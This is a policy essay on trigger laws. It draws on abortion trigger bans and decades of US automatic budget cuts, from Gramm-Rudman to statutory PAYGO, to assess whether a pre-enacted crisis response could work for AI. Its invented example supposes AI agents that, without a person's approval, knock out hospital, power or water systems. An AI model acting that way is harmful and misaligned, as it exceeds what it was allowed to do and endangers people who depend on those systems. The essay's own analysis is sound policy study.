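# Trigger laws: enacting a crisis response in advance, and whether this can work for AI

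## What a trigger law is and what it is meant to replace

A trigger law is one that a legislature enacts now but whose main measures take effect only if a stated condition is met. Supporters hope such a law will let a government respond to a crisis without first having to assemble a majority during it. Legislatures have used trigger laws for budget cuts, unemployment benefits and abortion bans, and some people who worry about AI now want something similar.

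In an invented example, a legislature passes an act about AI agents that can run commands on other organisations' computers. If such an agent, acting without a person's approval, knocks out a hospital, power or water system for more than 24 hours, and the national cybersecurity agency confirms this in writing, every company must switch off its agents of that class within three days and keep them off for 90 days. The *condition* is the outage, with a threshold of 24 hours. The *certifier*, which declares the condition met, is the agency here, but in other laws it is a formula. The *response* is the 90-day suspension. The fourth part, the *override*, is any later action that suspends, softens, postpones or repeals the response. A drafter can write an override into the act, for instance by letting the legislature end the suspension early, but courts and later legislatures can override the response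 even if the act doesn't provide for it.

All four parts were visible in the United States in the summer of 2022, after the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 decision that had protected abortion nationally. Thirteen states had trigger bans, but two weeks later several were not in effect, the news site The 19th (2022) reported. In Kentucky, Louisiana and South Dakota, the publication of the Court's opinion was enough to start the ban. The other ten states required a certifier, the attorney general, to review the decision and state in writing that no other law stood in the way. Idaho, Tennessee and Texas added a 30-day wait, counted from the Court's formal judgment, which comes some weeks after the opinion. Judges had also temporarily blocked the bans in Kentucky, Louisiana and Utah; in Louisiana, the plaintiffs argued that the law was too vague. Although a Supreme Court decision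 is about as clear a condition as a drafter could choose, lawyers still had to explain to the public which of the Court's documents counted in which state.

These bans show how a trigger law works, but they are a poor guide to political will because the legislatures that passed them already had the votes for a ban and lacked only the legal power to enforce it. The same is true of the labour law that Washington State's governor signed in March 2026. It prepares the state to take over responsibility for the bargaining rights of private-sector workers if federal law stops preventing it from doing so. OnLabor, a labour-law site, describes it as the latest state trigger law. With AI, the legislature usually has the power to act now but lacks the votes.

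In its pure form, a trigger law leaves nobody anything to decide except whether its condition has been met. It is easy to confuse with two other devices. A standing power is legal authority that an official already holds and may choose whether to use. A ready bill is fully drafted, but a legislature must still vote on it after the crisis. The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms and We Are Not Prepared* (2026), an opinion piece, asks for both: legislation "on the shelf" for when the political window opens, and legal authority to shut down a dangerous AI system the moment a crisis begins. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) recommends the international version of a ready bill, "off-the-shelf" treaty frameworks with red lines that governments have agreed beforehand.

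### Windows and political will

A measure that would cost an organised industry money seldom passes in ordinary times. The companies that would pay know they would be affected and have lobbyists, while most of the people it would protect do not know they need protection. The standard account of when such measures do pass comes from the political scientist John Kingdon, who studied health and transport policy in Washington and published his theory in 1984. As *Multiple streams analysis* (Cairney and Zahariadis, 2016) explains, Kingdon described three "streams" that run more or less independently: attention to problems, the slow development of solutions, and the politics that makes decision-makers willing to act. Large changes need all three to meet during a policy window, a short period, often after a crisis, when a measure that was politically impossible can pass.

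The streams move at different speeds. Attention can shift to a new problem overnight and fade as fast, but a workable solution takes years of drafts and objections before specialists will tolerate it. Most policy windows therefore close before anyone has used them, and the people who do succeed tend to be advocates who, in Kingdon's phrase, "lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand".

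Many people in AI policy assume that a crisis will eventually shift what is politically possible, according to *You (Yes You) Need a "February 2020" Checklist for AI Policy* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong. Some past crises have had this effect. Chatham House cites the 1986 Chernobyl accident, which led to binding conventions on nuclear safety that Cold War tensions had blocked, and the banking reforms after the financial crisis of 2007–08. It adds that not every crisis changes governance.

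Famous cases are a biased sample, because people rarely write about crises that failed to open a policy window. *Exposure to natural hazard events unassociated with policy change* (Nohrstedt, Mazzoleni and colleagues, 2021) compared the number and severity of natural disasters in 85 countries over eight years with changes in each country's policy for reducing disaster risk. It found generally no association after controlling for income, type of hazard and how good the policy was to begin with. Because this is an average over many floods and storms, a single shocking event could still prompt a legislature to act, but the result is a reason not to plan on it. Kingdon's theory is not much help with forecasting either. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, reports complaints that researchers who apply the theory fail to define and measure its main concepts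 consistently, which makes policy windows easier to recognise in hindsight than in advance.

A window supplies what people usually call political will, a notoriously empty phrase. *Defining Political Will* (Post, Raile and Raile, 2010) quotes an earlier writer's complaint that it is "never defined except by its absence". The paper says political will exists when a sufficient set of decision-makers shares an understanding of a problem that is formally on the agenda and is committed to a solution they believe could work. Who makes up a sufficient set depends on the institutions, since some people must approve the solution and others need only refrain from blocking it. For present purposes, political will can be defined more simply as the votes and official attention needed to adopt a measure over the opposition of those it would burden. These can be roughly counted, and a trigger law could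 help by changing who has to gather them.

### The reversed default

Suppose the outage in the invented example happens in the United States and no trigger law exists. Supporters of a suspension need a majority in the House of Representatives. In the Senate, most bills need 60 of the 100 members to end debate and then a majority to pass. Supporters then need the president's signature, or two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto. If they fail at any of these steps, the agents keep running.

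Now suppose that Congress passed the trigger law three years earlier. The agency certifies the outage and the suspension begins. The companies and their allies are now the ones who need a bill, and theirs must also go through the House, the Senate and the president. If the bill fails at any step, the agents stay off. The table shows the effect in the Senate alone, assuming the House and the president would accept whatever the Senate passes.

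| Senators who favour the suspension | Without a trigger law | With a trigger law already enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 or more | Supporters can pass it | It stands |
| 41 to 59 | Opponents block it | It stands |
| 40 or fewer | Opponents block it | Opponents can repeal it |

Only the middle row changes, and it is a wide row. Political scientists call this region the gridlock zone: the range in which no change to existing law can get past everyone with a veto, whatever existing law happens to be. The legal scholar David Kamin (2017), in *Legislating for Good Times and Bad*, argues that preset adjustments are useful because they can move policy inside this zone when Congress cannot. He also notes the limit. An adjustment that carried policy outside the zone would not last, since a coalition could form to undo it. In terms of the table, the trigger law has cut the support that a suspension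 needs on the day of the crisis from 60 senators to 41. It has not cut it to zero. (A friendly president lowers the bar further, because 34 senators can sustain a veto. Some budget bills escape the 60-vote rule, however, and the Senate can change its own rules.)

Congress's limited attention, like the need for votes, favors the law already in place. Kamin lists this limited agenda, along with the veto gates, among the reasons Congress moves in jumps. From 1947 to 2015, around 45 percent of the yearly changes in the budget's subcategories were of 10 percent or more after inflation, while much of the rest were small. A bill can die because nobody got round to it, and once a trigger law is in place, this can happen to its opponents' bill to repeal it.

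Congress has used a reversed default to close military bases. A commission drew up a list, and the closures went ahead unless Congress voted to reject the whole list. In *Policy Leadership and the Blame Trap* (2013), the political scientist R. Kent Weaver counts several rounds of this as a substantial success. He thinks it worked because the parties did not disagree deeply about the substance and mainly needed to avoid blame from angry voters. On questions that divide the parties more sharply, Congress has mostly refused to protect a commission's proposals in this way.

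That refusal points to the obvious difficulty. The trigger law itself must pass the House, the Senate and the president before a crisis creates the opportunity to legislate, so it is unclear why it should be any easier to pass than the suspension itself. It may be easier because the two sides disagree about the odds. A company that thinks a serious incident almost impossible gives up little, by its own estimate, when it accepts a suspension that only such an incident would start, while people who think an incident likely gain a lot by theirs. Kamin offers another answer, which is that a majority that expects its successors to be gridlocked has reason to write the adjustment into law while it can. Neither answer helps a drafter whose opponents have the votes to block the law and see no reason to bargain.

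Another objection, one of principle, is that the reversed default lets a past majority overrule a present one, because 41 senators can protect the response even if most legislators have come to dislike it. Kamin accepts that a minority could shield a bad adjustment, but he denies that this is special to triggers, since every statute outlives the majority that passed it. He also expects most adjustments to serve the majority, because a broad coalition chose them with that in mind. His argument is more convincing for pensions and unemployment benefits, where the enacting coalition knows roughly what the future problem will look like, than for AI, which may have changed a great deal by the time the condition is met.

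### Why legislators would bind themselves early

The best-known argument for deciding in advance comes from economics. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but the people who must carry it out will later have good reason to drop it. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain. Society would be better off with no houses there, but once houses stand there, dams and levees are worth their cost. The government can announce that it will never build levees, but builders can work out that it will want to once the houses are up. So they build the houses, and army engineers then build the levees. A law against building on the flood plain would have prevented this.

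Kydland and Prescott stress that the officials in this story may weigh the entire future correctly each time they decide. But nothing makes tomorrow's officials consider how the expectation of their decision affects what people do today. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion*, which retells the story with bailouts for flood victims in place of levees, concludes that the public will discount a promise of "no bailouts" unless a binding rule backs it.

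The same trap could easily arise with AI. A government says that it will suspend a class of agents after a serious incident. Companies expect that by then hospitals and banks will depend on the agents and the government will consider a suspension too disruptive, so they sell the agents without arranging any fallback. When the incident comes, a suspension really is too disruptive. If companies believed the government would follow through, they would build the fallback, and the law might do much of its good without ever being triggered. But companies have reason to doubt it, because a legislature can repeal its own statutes, and an ordinary trigger law is binding only to the extent that veto gates make it hard to repeal.

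Voters react more strongly to losses than to gains, and *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (Weaver, 1986) argues that politicians therefore care more about escaping blame than about earning credit. Weaver uses this to explain why legislators give up control. His test case is indexation, the automatic adjustment of benefits and taxes for inflation. Without it, legislators could vote for a pension increase in every election year and claim the credit. Yet by the time *Automatic Government* (Weaver, 1988) was published, programmes that made up more than a third of the US federal budget had indexing provisions. Legislators had often given up the credit because they feared blame for unpopular decisions and outcomes more.

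The argument is even stronger for unpopular measures. In his 2013 paper, Weaver describes "government by autopilot", in which legislators want a painful adjustment to happen later, by formula, and with "clean hands". Several European countries have passed laws that automatically cut pensions or raise the retirement age in response to longer lives and worsening pension finances. But the desire to avoid blame, which helps such a law pass, can also undo it. When the cuts are near, voters may blame the politicians who could have stopped them, and Weaver reports that Swedish and German politicians softened their automatic pension cuts before elections.

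He distinguishes autopilot from a strategy he calls "feet to the fire", which uses the same mechanism for a different purpose. Legislators who use it do not want the response to happen. They make it so unpleasant that they will have to agree on something else first, as Congress did with sequestration, the automatic cancellation of federal spending that the Gramm-Rudman Act introduced in 1985. Someone drafting a trigger law for AI has to know which of the two she is writing. She can make a suspension as drastic as she likes if it is only a threat, but not if officials will have to enforce it on systems that people use every day.

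### Five requirements

The claim to test, then, is that a legislature can gather the political will for a crisis response beforehand, when the matter is calm, and store it in a statute. For that to work, five things have to go right:

1. **The legislature enacts the law in time.** It has to pass before the crisis, and so probably without a window.
2. **The law survives until the crisis.** Opponents have every quiet year in between to repeal it or to raise the threshold.
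3. **The law fires.** A trigger that does not fire in a real crisis is a miss. One that fires without a crisis is a false alarm, and false alarms give opponents their best argument for repeal.
4. **Officials carry out the response, and nobody overrides it.** Kentucky's abortion ban took effect the moment the Court published its opinion, and within two weeks a judge had blocked it.
5. **The response fits the crisis.** Someone chose it years earlier, with some other crisis in mind.

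Any one of these five requirements can fail while the others hold. If each had, for illustration, an 80 percent chance of being met given that the earlier ones were, all five would be met about one time in three. The requirements also conflict. A very high threshold makes a law easier to pass and gives people little reason to repeal it, but it also makes the trigger more likely to miss a real crisis. A mild response will probably survive legal challenges from the companies but may do very little about the agents.

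## Automatic budget cuts in the United States since 1985

The longest-running test of trigger laws is Congress's use of them on its own budget, in four versions since 1985. The response has always been sequestration (automatic spending cuts), but the condition that triggers it has changed. At first it was a forecast deficit above a fixed target. Later it was new legislation that broke a spending cap or cost more than it saved, and in 2011 it was a committee's failure to agree on a plan.

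### The Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act

In fiscal year 1985 the federal deficit reached $212 billion, or 5.1 percent of GDP, about twice the average share of the late 1970s. According to *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (Lynch, 2011), President Reagan wanted to cut domestic programmes and spend more on defence. The Democratic House disliked that combination, and the Republican Senate thought the resulting deficit too high. After seven months the two chambers agreed on a budget plan that assumed $55.5 billion in savings, but they had not yet passed the laws needed to produce them. When Congress then had to pass a bill raising the legal limit on federal debt, Senators Phil Gramm, Warren Rudman and Ernest Hollings attached their own plan to it. Reagan signed the bill in December 1985 "with great reluctance", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Origins of the Sequester*,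 because he could not reject the plan without also rejecting the higher debt limit.

Gramm-Rudman was meant to avoid deadlock over the deficit, but it needed a policy window to pass. The debt limit has repeatedly provided such windows, because the government eventually reaches the limit and Congress has to pass something. Congress also used debt-limit bills to revise Gramm-Rudman in 1987 and to create new automatic cuts in 2010 and 2011. Supporters of an AI trigger law would have to find some other bill that Congress has to pass.

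The act set a maximum deficit for each fiscal year, from $171.9 billion in 1986 down to zero in 1991. (A fiscal year begins in the previous October, so fiscal 1988 began on October 1, 1987.) Congress and the president could meet the target with any mixture of taxes and spending cuts they liked. The automatic part went as follows:

1. In August, the president's Office of Management and Budget and the Congressional Budget Office each forecast the deficit for the coming fiscal year, and they averaged their figures.
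2. The Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit agency, reviewed the forecast and reported how large a cut it required. In fiscal years 1987 to 1990, a forecast could exceed the target by up to $10 billion without any cut.
3. The president had to order exactly the cuts in that report, and agencies held back the money from October 1.
4. Congress had until early October to pass savings of its own. The forecasters then counted the new laws but kept their August assumptions about the economy.
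5. On October 15 the president issued a final order for whatever cut was still necessary.

Under the 1987 version of the rules, a forecast deficit that exceeded the target by more than the $10 billion margin required a cut equal to the entire excess. A forecast $9.9 billion above the target therefore required no cut, while one $10.1 billion above it required a cut of $10.1 billion.

Half of the cut had to come from defence and half from everything else, at a uniform percentage within each half. Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps, veterans' pensions and interest on the debt were exempt, and Medicare could lose at most 2 percent (1 percent in the first year). The Informed Budgeteer's *Sequesters* (2011), a bulletin of the Senate Budget Committee, puts the exempt share at about two-thirds of all spending, so the whole cut fell on the remaining third. According to Lynch, advocates of exempt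 programmes had less reason to bargain because the cut would not affect those programmes. Lynch adds that a programme Congress had already trimmed could lose money a second time because others had grown.

None of this worried the sponsors much, because they did not expect the automatic cuts to happen. Gramm later told a Senate committee that it was "never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester", and that he had wanted the threat to force a compromise, a strategy Weaver calls "feet to the fire". Richard Kogan, who worked on the bill as a House staffer, says in Alabama Public Radio's *The Last Time Congress Built A Doomsday Machine* that it was "designed to be stupid".

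### What happened at each firing

The table compares the targets with the deficits that followed, in billions of dollars. The history of the orders comes from *The Sequestration Process and Across-the-Board Spending Cuts for FY2000* (Keith, 2000), a Congressional Research Service report.

| Fiscal year | Target in the 1985 law | Target after 1987 | Actual deficit | Automatic cut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
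| 1986 | 171.9 | | 221.2 | 11.7; void in court, then passed again by vote |
| 1987 | 144 | | about 149 | None; forecast 3 below the threshold |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 155.1 | 20.0; Congress replaced it after two months |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | about 153 | None; forecast 0.5 below the threshold |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 220.4 | 16.1; Congress reduced it to 4.6 |
| 1991 | 0 | 64 | | More than 80; Congress suspended it, then rescinded it |

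The deficit exceeded the target every year, including the years in which the forecast had passed the test.

The act triggered its first cut almost at once. Fiscal 1986 was already under way when the act passed, and the forecast deficit was $48.6 billion above the target, but the act limited that year's cut to $11.7 billion. Reagan ordered the cut on February 1, 1986. Six days later a federal court held the procedure unconstitutional, and in July the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two in *Bowsher v. Synar*. The act relied on the Comptroller General to certify the cuts, but Congress can remove the Comptroller General from office, and the judges ruled that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power.

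Congress had expected a legal challenge and had written a fallback into the act. If the courts struck down the certifier's role, a joint committee would put the same cuts into a resolution for Congress to vote on. Congress passed the resolution within ten days of the ruling, and Reagan signed it on July 31. Keith therefore counts the 1986 savings as fully achieved. But this was the only large Gramm-Rudman cut to survive in full, and it survived because a majority voted for it a second time. The Bipartisan Policy Center points out that it was also easy to accept because legislators had known its size when they passed the act.

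The next year there was still no valid certifier, and Congress faced a much larger cut. In August 1987 the averaged deficit forecast for fiscal 1988 was $45.4 billion over the target. Under the fallback, the cuts would take effect only if Congress voted for them, and both chambers put off the vote. In September they raised the 1988 deficit target by $36 billion and moved the deadline for a balanced budget from 1991 to 1993. They also made the director of the Office of Management and Budget the new certifier, which solved the constitutional problem because the director works for the president.

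The revised law triggered automatic cuts in October 1987. The final order cut most defence programmes by 10.5 percent and other non-exempt programmes by 8.5 percent, for expected savings of $20 billion. On the day Reagan signed it, negotiators from Congress and the White House agreed on a two-year plan instead, and in December Congress cancelled the order and restored the money. The Congressional Budget Office estimated the savings from the laws that replaced it at about $34 billion. This is the best evidence that the threat could work as intended, since legislators replaced the cuts with larger savings. However, the first order came the day after the stock market crash of October 19, and nobody can say how much of the pressure to agree came from the law and how much from the markets.

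In October 1989, President George H. W. Bush ordered a cut of $16.1 billion for fiscal 1990. By the end of December, Congress had replaced it with a smaller cut that saved $4.55 billion. According to the Informed Budgeteer, none of the three orders from 1986 to 1990 "were allowed to stand unchanged". Congress had to re-enact one, and it replaced the other two.

A fourth order followed in 1990. The deficit target for fiscal 1991 was $64 billion and the October forecast was $147.3 billion, so the formula called for cutting non-exempt defence programmes by about 35 percent and other programmes by about 32 percent. Congress suspended the orders through several temporary funding laws while its leaders negotiated with Bush, partly at Andrews Air Force Base. They agreed on about $500 billion of savings over five years, including tax increases that broke Bush's campaign pledge. The law that carried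 out the deal rescinded the orders and, in effect, abolished the deficit targets.

### How Congress met the targets on paper

Gramm-Rudman's automatic cuts depended on a forecast of the deficit, which Congress and the White House could change without changing the deficit itself. If the forecaster assumes faster growth, expected tax revenue rises and the required cut shrinks. Mitchell (1990), in *Save the Gramm-Rudman Sequester*, blames Congress for most of the overly optimistic forecasts. Alabama Public Radio reported that Congress and the White House agreed to "cook the books". In October 1989, the official deficit estimate for fiscal 1990 was $116.1 billion. Congress then reduced the automatic cut and passed other savings, which together were supposed to bring the estimate below the $110 billion threshold. Within weeks, the Office of Management and Budget had revised its estimate to $122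 billion, and the actual deficit was $220.4 billion. Some of this gap was an honest forecasting error, as the economy weakened during 1990, but the law did not distinguish such errors from forecasts that were optimistic for political convenience.

The forecasts for 1987 and 1989 were $3 billion and $0.5 billion below the threshold, in a budget of more than $1,000 billion. Either result could be luck, but legislators and budget officials more likely looked for savings until the forecast passed and then stopped, as one would expect when going slightly over the threshold triggers large cuts.

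The test came only once a year, so Congress could help meet a target by changing the date of a payment. Mitchell, even while defending the law, lists tricks that include shifted dates for Medicare and farm payments. For example, if the forecast deficit for fiscal 1991 were too high and federal employees were due to be paid on October 1, 1990, the first day of that fiscal year, Congress could pay them the same money on September 30. The cost would then fall in fiscal 1990, whose only test took place almost a year earlier, so it would never count against any target.

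Congress also changed what counted as part of the budget. In 1989 it moved the Postal Service outside the official totals and claimed $1.7 billion in savings, although the Treasury had to borrow as much as before. It then required the Postal Service to pay $400 million to an agency still inside the budget, and counted that as deficit reduction too. Moving the Farm Credit System out of the budget added another $400 million in claimed savings.

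Selling an asset, such as a government loan portfolio, brings in cash once and does not reduce the next year's deficit. The economist Robert Reischauer estimated in 1990 that about half of the deficit reduction of the Gramm-Rudman years came from one-time savings, including such sales. Auerbach (2008) reports this estimate in *Federal Budget Rules* and adds supporting evidence of his own. He added up the savings from all budget legislation by how soon they would arrive. Under the rules before and after Gramm-Rudman, the savings grew over the five years following a law's passage. Under Gramm-Rudman, they were concentrated much more heavily in the year of passage, the only year the test covered.

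There was no further check after October 15, so Congress could approve new spending on October 16 without setting off a second cut. The only obstacle was a Senate rule that required 60 votes for legislation that would increase the deficit. Mitchell proposed a second test halfway through the year, which would have made gaming harder, and a supermajority requirement for rescinding a cut once it had taken effect.

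### Spending caps and pay-as-you-go from 1990 to 2002

The Budget Enforcement Act of 1990 kept sequestration but changed what triggered it. Under Gramm-Rudman, a recession could push the deficit over the target even if Congress had done nothing. The new act tied cuts only to Congress's own decisions. It capped discretionary spending, which Congress approves each year. It also introduced a pay-as-you-go rule for taxes and mandatory spending, which is spending that standing laws such as Medicare's require without a yearly vote. Under this rule, the new laws of each session, taken together, must not increase the deficit. If spending in a category exceeded its cap, only that category would be cut.

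The rules also countered several of the tricks. They covered several years at a time, so moving a payday by one day gained less. If Congress broke a cap by approving extra spending mid-year, the president had to order a cut within weeks.

Lynch notes another difference. Gramm-Rudman contained no savings and was supposed to force a later Congress to find them, while the 1990 rules protected savings that Congress had just passed in the same bill. A majority for lower deficits already existed in 1990, so the trigger only had to preserve an agreement, which is much easier than producing one.

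The rules held for most of a decade and produced only two automatic cuts, both in fiscal 1991 and both accidental. The first resulted from a drafting error in a foreign aid bill, and Congress reversed it. The second was the only order under the 1990 act that Congress let stand. It took $13 from every million dollars in the affected accounts, or $2.4 million in total, and the Comptroller General later said it was due to a miscalculation.

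Fiscal discipline ended after the budget moved into surplus in 1998. Congress first labelled ordinary spending as "emergency" spending, which the caps did not cover; Auerbach notes that much of the 1999 total had little to do with emergencies. In 2000 it passed a spending bill that would have triggered a $6.8 billion cut, with a clause forbidding the president to order it. After the 2001 tax cut, by the Informed Budgeteer's account, the pay-as-you-go rule required a cut of $126 billion for fiscal 2003, but the programmes open to cuts totalled only about $31 billion, a quarter of that. Congress instead removed about $800 billion of costs from the official tally and let the rules expire.

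### Did the cuts restrain spending?

Mitchell, writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in April 1990, thought that Gramm-Rudman had clearly succeeded. After inflation, federal spending had grown by 4 percent a year from 1980 to 1985 and by only 1.4 percent a year since. In 1985 the Congressional Budget Office had projected a deficit of $296 billion for 1990, and the government now expected $123.8 billion. Mitchell credited the law with most of this improvement. Legislators who wanted a new programme now had to say how they would pay for it, and he thought many of them disliked the law for this reason.

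His evidence for 1990 no longer held by the end of the year. The actual deficit was $220.4 billion, so the improvement on the 1985 projection was about $76 billion instead of $172 billion. The slowdown in spending is better evidence, but a before-and-after comparison cannot show what caused it.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argued that Bush's opponents were nearly helpless as long as he preferred the cuts to higher taxes. To repeal the cuts or replace them with a tax increase, Congress had to pass a bill, which Bush could veto. The reversed default did favour the president, but only if he was willing to let the cuts happen. When they came to a third of non-exempt defence spending, he chose to negotiate and accepted the taxes.

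Critics thought the law was a failure. Hollings, one of its three sponsors, announced on the Senate floor that he wanted a "divorce" from it. Keith judges the targets "ineffective on the whole" and calculates that in the three years when a cut took effect, the deficit exceeded the target by about $60 billion on average. The Bipartisan Policy Center agrees that Congress routinely weakened or delayed the cuts, but it credits the law with forcing the 1990 agreement, because the cut threatened for 1991 was so large, and says the agreement helped produce the surpluses later in the decade. If that is right, the trigger worked by creating a crisis in which the parties still had to find the political will to act.

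Auerbach tried to separate the effect of the rules from everything else that was going on. Totals are a poor guide, because the economy, the party in power and the end of the Cold War all affected them. So he asked whether budget decisions followed a different pattern under each set of rules. Under Gramm-Rudman, an extra dollar of deficit in one year went with a fall of about 16 cents in the next year's change in domestic discretionary spending, a link that had been absent in the preceding decade. That is what a binding deficit target should produce. He also found signs that Congress tightened the budget when the economy weakened, the opposite of what economists usually advise. This fits too, because a recession raises the deficit while a fixed target stays where it is. (The act allowed Congress to suspend the targets in a recession, but only by passing another resolution.)

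The evidence is thin, because the 16-cent estimate rests on four yearly observations, from which Auerbach had to estimate three coefficients, and the result for recessions is not statistically significant. He also could not confirm Mitchell's main claim. Domestic discretionary spending shrank as a share of the economy in those years, but it rose after he adjusted for economic and budget conditions. After the same adjustment, new legislation still reduced the deficit under Gramm-Rudman, with all of the net reduction coming from higher revenue. Auerbach concludes that the rules had some effect beyond formalizing what Congress meant to do anyway, and that any success in controlling deficits is "highly tentative".

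He suggests why a rule might matter even if a simple majority can repeal it. Suppose every legislator wants a low deficit but also wants money for her own district. Without a limit, each pushes for her own project because she expects the others to do the same, and they end up with a deficit that none of them wanted. With a limit, one member's project has to displace another's, so the demands partly cancel out. On this account, the trigger helps a majority act on a preference it already has but cannot create that preference. Auerbach observes that each set of rules stopped operating once it required much more than Congress wanted. Kamin's gridlock zone implies the same.

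### The Budget Control Act of 2011

Twenty years later, Congress again used the threat of unacceptable cuts to force itself to reduce the deficit. Deficits had averaged 9 percent of GDP over three years, and federal debt was again nearing its legal limit. The Budget Control Act of August 2011 capped discretionary spending for ten years and created a joint committee of both chambers to find at least $1.2 trillion more in savings. If Congress had not enacted a plan from the committee by January 15, 2012, automatic cuts of the same size would begin a year later, half of them in defence. The Office of Management and Budget's *OMB Report Pursuant to the Sequestration Transparency Act of 2012* states that the cuts were "never intended to be implemented". They were meant to pressure both parties into a deal, one through defence and the other through domestic programmes.

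This was far better drafted than Gramm-Rudman. The condition was the absence of a law, which anyone could check and no forecast could change. When the committee missed its deadline, the certifier had only arithmetic to do. GAO's *March 1 Joint Committee Sequestration for Fiscal Year 2013* (2013), a legal opinion from Congress's auditors, sets out the calculation. The certifier subtracted 18 percent from $1.2 trillion for the interest that a smaller debt would save, then divided the remainder by nine years to get $109.3 billion a year. In January 2013 Congress postponed the start by two months and reduced the first year's cuts by $24 billion, to $85.3 billion. On March 1 President Obama ordered cuts of 7.8 percent to most defence programmes, 5 percent to most domestic ones and 2 percent to Medicare. The auditors found that every step complied with the law. Later that month Congress rearranged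 some funding, which reduced the total to about $80 billion, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *How $85 Billion Became $80 Billion*.

The trigger fired and officials made the cuts, but the threat of cuts had failed to produce a compromise. Such a threat works only if both parties would rather compromise than have it carried out. Evidently too many legislators preferred the cuts to any compromise on offer.

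From fiscal 2014 the automatic reduction lowered the caps on discretionary spending, and Congress raised those caps in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019. The Congressional Research Service's *The Budget Control Act* (2019) lists the caps for each year, so it is possible to work out how much of the reduction lasted. The figures below are in billions of dollars and combine defence and non-defence spending.

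| Fiscal years | Original caps of August 2011 | After the automatic reduction | After the later laws |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2014 to 2017 | 4,390 | 4,022 | 4,161 |
| 2018 to 2021 | 4,780 | 4,423 | 5,040 |

In the first four years, Congress restored $139 billion of a $368 billion reduction, so more than 60 percent of it remained. That was a larger effect than anything Gramm-Rudman achieved through its own cuts. In the last four years, Congress restored the full reduction and exceeded the original caps by $260 billion. These figures somewhat overstate the law's effect, because money for wars and emergencies did not count against the caps and Congress could label unlimited amounts that way.

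The 2011 act also made a yearly automatic cut to mandatory programmes, including the 2 percent from Medicare, and this part of the response has lasted, although it was supposed to end in 2021. Whenever Congress raised the caps, it extended this cut, and by 2019 the end date had moved to 2029. The extensions let legislators spend more now and point to savings years away. The parties could not tolerate the harsher part of the response, so it lost its force, and extending the milder cut became a convenient way to pay for escaping it. The milder cut was worth about $20.7 billion in fiscal 2020, and the government ordered it again for 2026.

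### The pay-as-you-go law of 2010

The other automatic cut still in law has never taken effect. In February 2010, in another debt-limit bill, Congress revived the pay-as-you-go rule for taxes and mandatory spending. The Office of Management and Budget records the cost of new laws on two scorecards, one averaging it over five years and the other over ten. If the laws of one session add $10 billion to deficits over five years and $40 billion over ten, the first scorecard records $2 billion a year and the second $4 billion a year. If either scorecard shows a debit when a session ends, the president has 14 days to order a cut equal to the larger debit. Social Security and most programmes for people on low incomes are exempt, and Medicare can be cut by at most 4 percent.

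Congress has avoided automatic cuts under the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act in two ways, both tallied in the Congressional Research Service's *Budgetary Effects Excluded or Eliminated from the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Scorecards* (2026). Between 2010 and 2025, it passed 82 measures whose costs or savings were kept off the scorecards at least in part, usually because the measure contained a sentence excluding them or designated the spending as an emergency. Five other provisions erased existing balances, including one that erased savings. Together, the two methods removed about $17 trillion from the ten-year scorecard.

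The trigger's condition is weak because only a new law can add a cost to the scorecard, and whoever has the votes to pass that law normally has the votes to prevent the cuts by adding one sentence to the same bill. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *Congress to Wipe $3.4 Trillion from PAYGO Scorecard* says the rule has nonetheless stopped many expensive bills from being considered. That may be true, and a count of cuts would not show it, but the paper gives no examples.

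The extra sentence exempting a bill from pay-as-you-go is a problem in reconciliation, a procedure that lets certain budget bills pass the Senate with a simple majority. Senators can object to provisions that are extraneous to the budget, and the exemption could count as extraneous, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory PAYGO and Budget Reconciliation Legislation*. A party can therefore pass an expensive law with 51 votes and then need 60 to cancel the automatic cut. The Democrats' pandemic relief law of 2021 added about $2 trillion to the ten-year scorecard. Congress first moved the balances for 2023 and 2024 to 2025, then set all balances to zero in December 2024 (Lynch 2026).

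The Republicans' tax law of July 2025, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, was the largest case yet. The Congressional Budget Office's *CBO's Estimates of the Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Effects of Public Law 119-21* (2025) put its cost at $3.4 trillion over ten years and the required cut for fiscal 2026 at $415 billion. Only $45 billion of that could come from Medicare. The other programmes open to cuts had about $120 billion in total, so the president would have had to cancel all of that money and would still have been $250 billion short.

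Congress cleared the balance in November 2025, in the bill that ended a government shutdown. Section 8001(d) provides that the balances on both scorecards "shall be zero" when the session ends. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget reported that Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, had submitted an amendment to remove the waiver, but that the House had not yet scheduled a vote on it. In January 2026 the Office of Management and Budget's *2025 Statutory Pay-As-You-Go Act Annual Report* (2026) recorded that the year's laws had added $529 billion a year to the five-year scorecard and $444 billion a year to the ten-year one, that Congress had removed both amounts, and that no order was necessary. The office disagreed with these figures because it thought that extending existing tax cuts should count as costing nothing, which would turn the tax law into a saving of $1.4 trillion.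 But the 2010 act fixes the method, so the office entered the cost anyway, though the waiver meant that this did not affect the outcome.

In the Washington Examiner's *Congress used government funding bill to 'erase' $3.4 trillion in deficits*, the budget analyst Romina Boccia said the clause was in the funding bill because of "getting those 60 votes". Republicans held 53 Senate seats and needed votes from the other party, so in principle the Democrats had the blocking power that a reversed default is supposed to give a minority. To use it, senators who had opposed the tax law would have had to prolong the shutdown and insist on cutting Medicare by $45 billion.

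## Choosing the condition and the threshold, from unemployment to AI job losses

Gramm-Rudman's condition was a forecast, and the officials who made it could adjust it. The actual deficit would have been much harder to dispute, but nobody knows it until the year is over and the money has been spent. Most possible conditions involve a similar trade-off. Ideally, a condition tracks the harm the law is meant to address, changes early enough for the response to help, relies on frequently published figures, and is hard to dispute. The outage in the invented AI law is plainly harmful and fairly easy to verify, but it comes late. A suspension could prevent the next hospital outage but not the one that triggered it.

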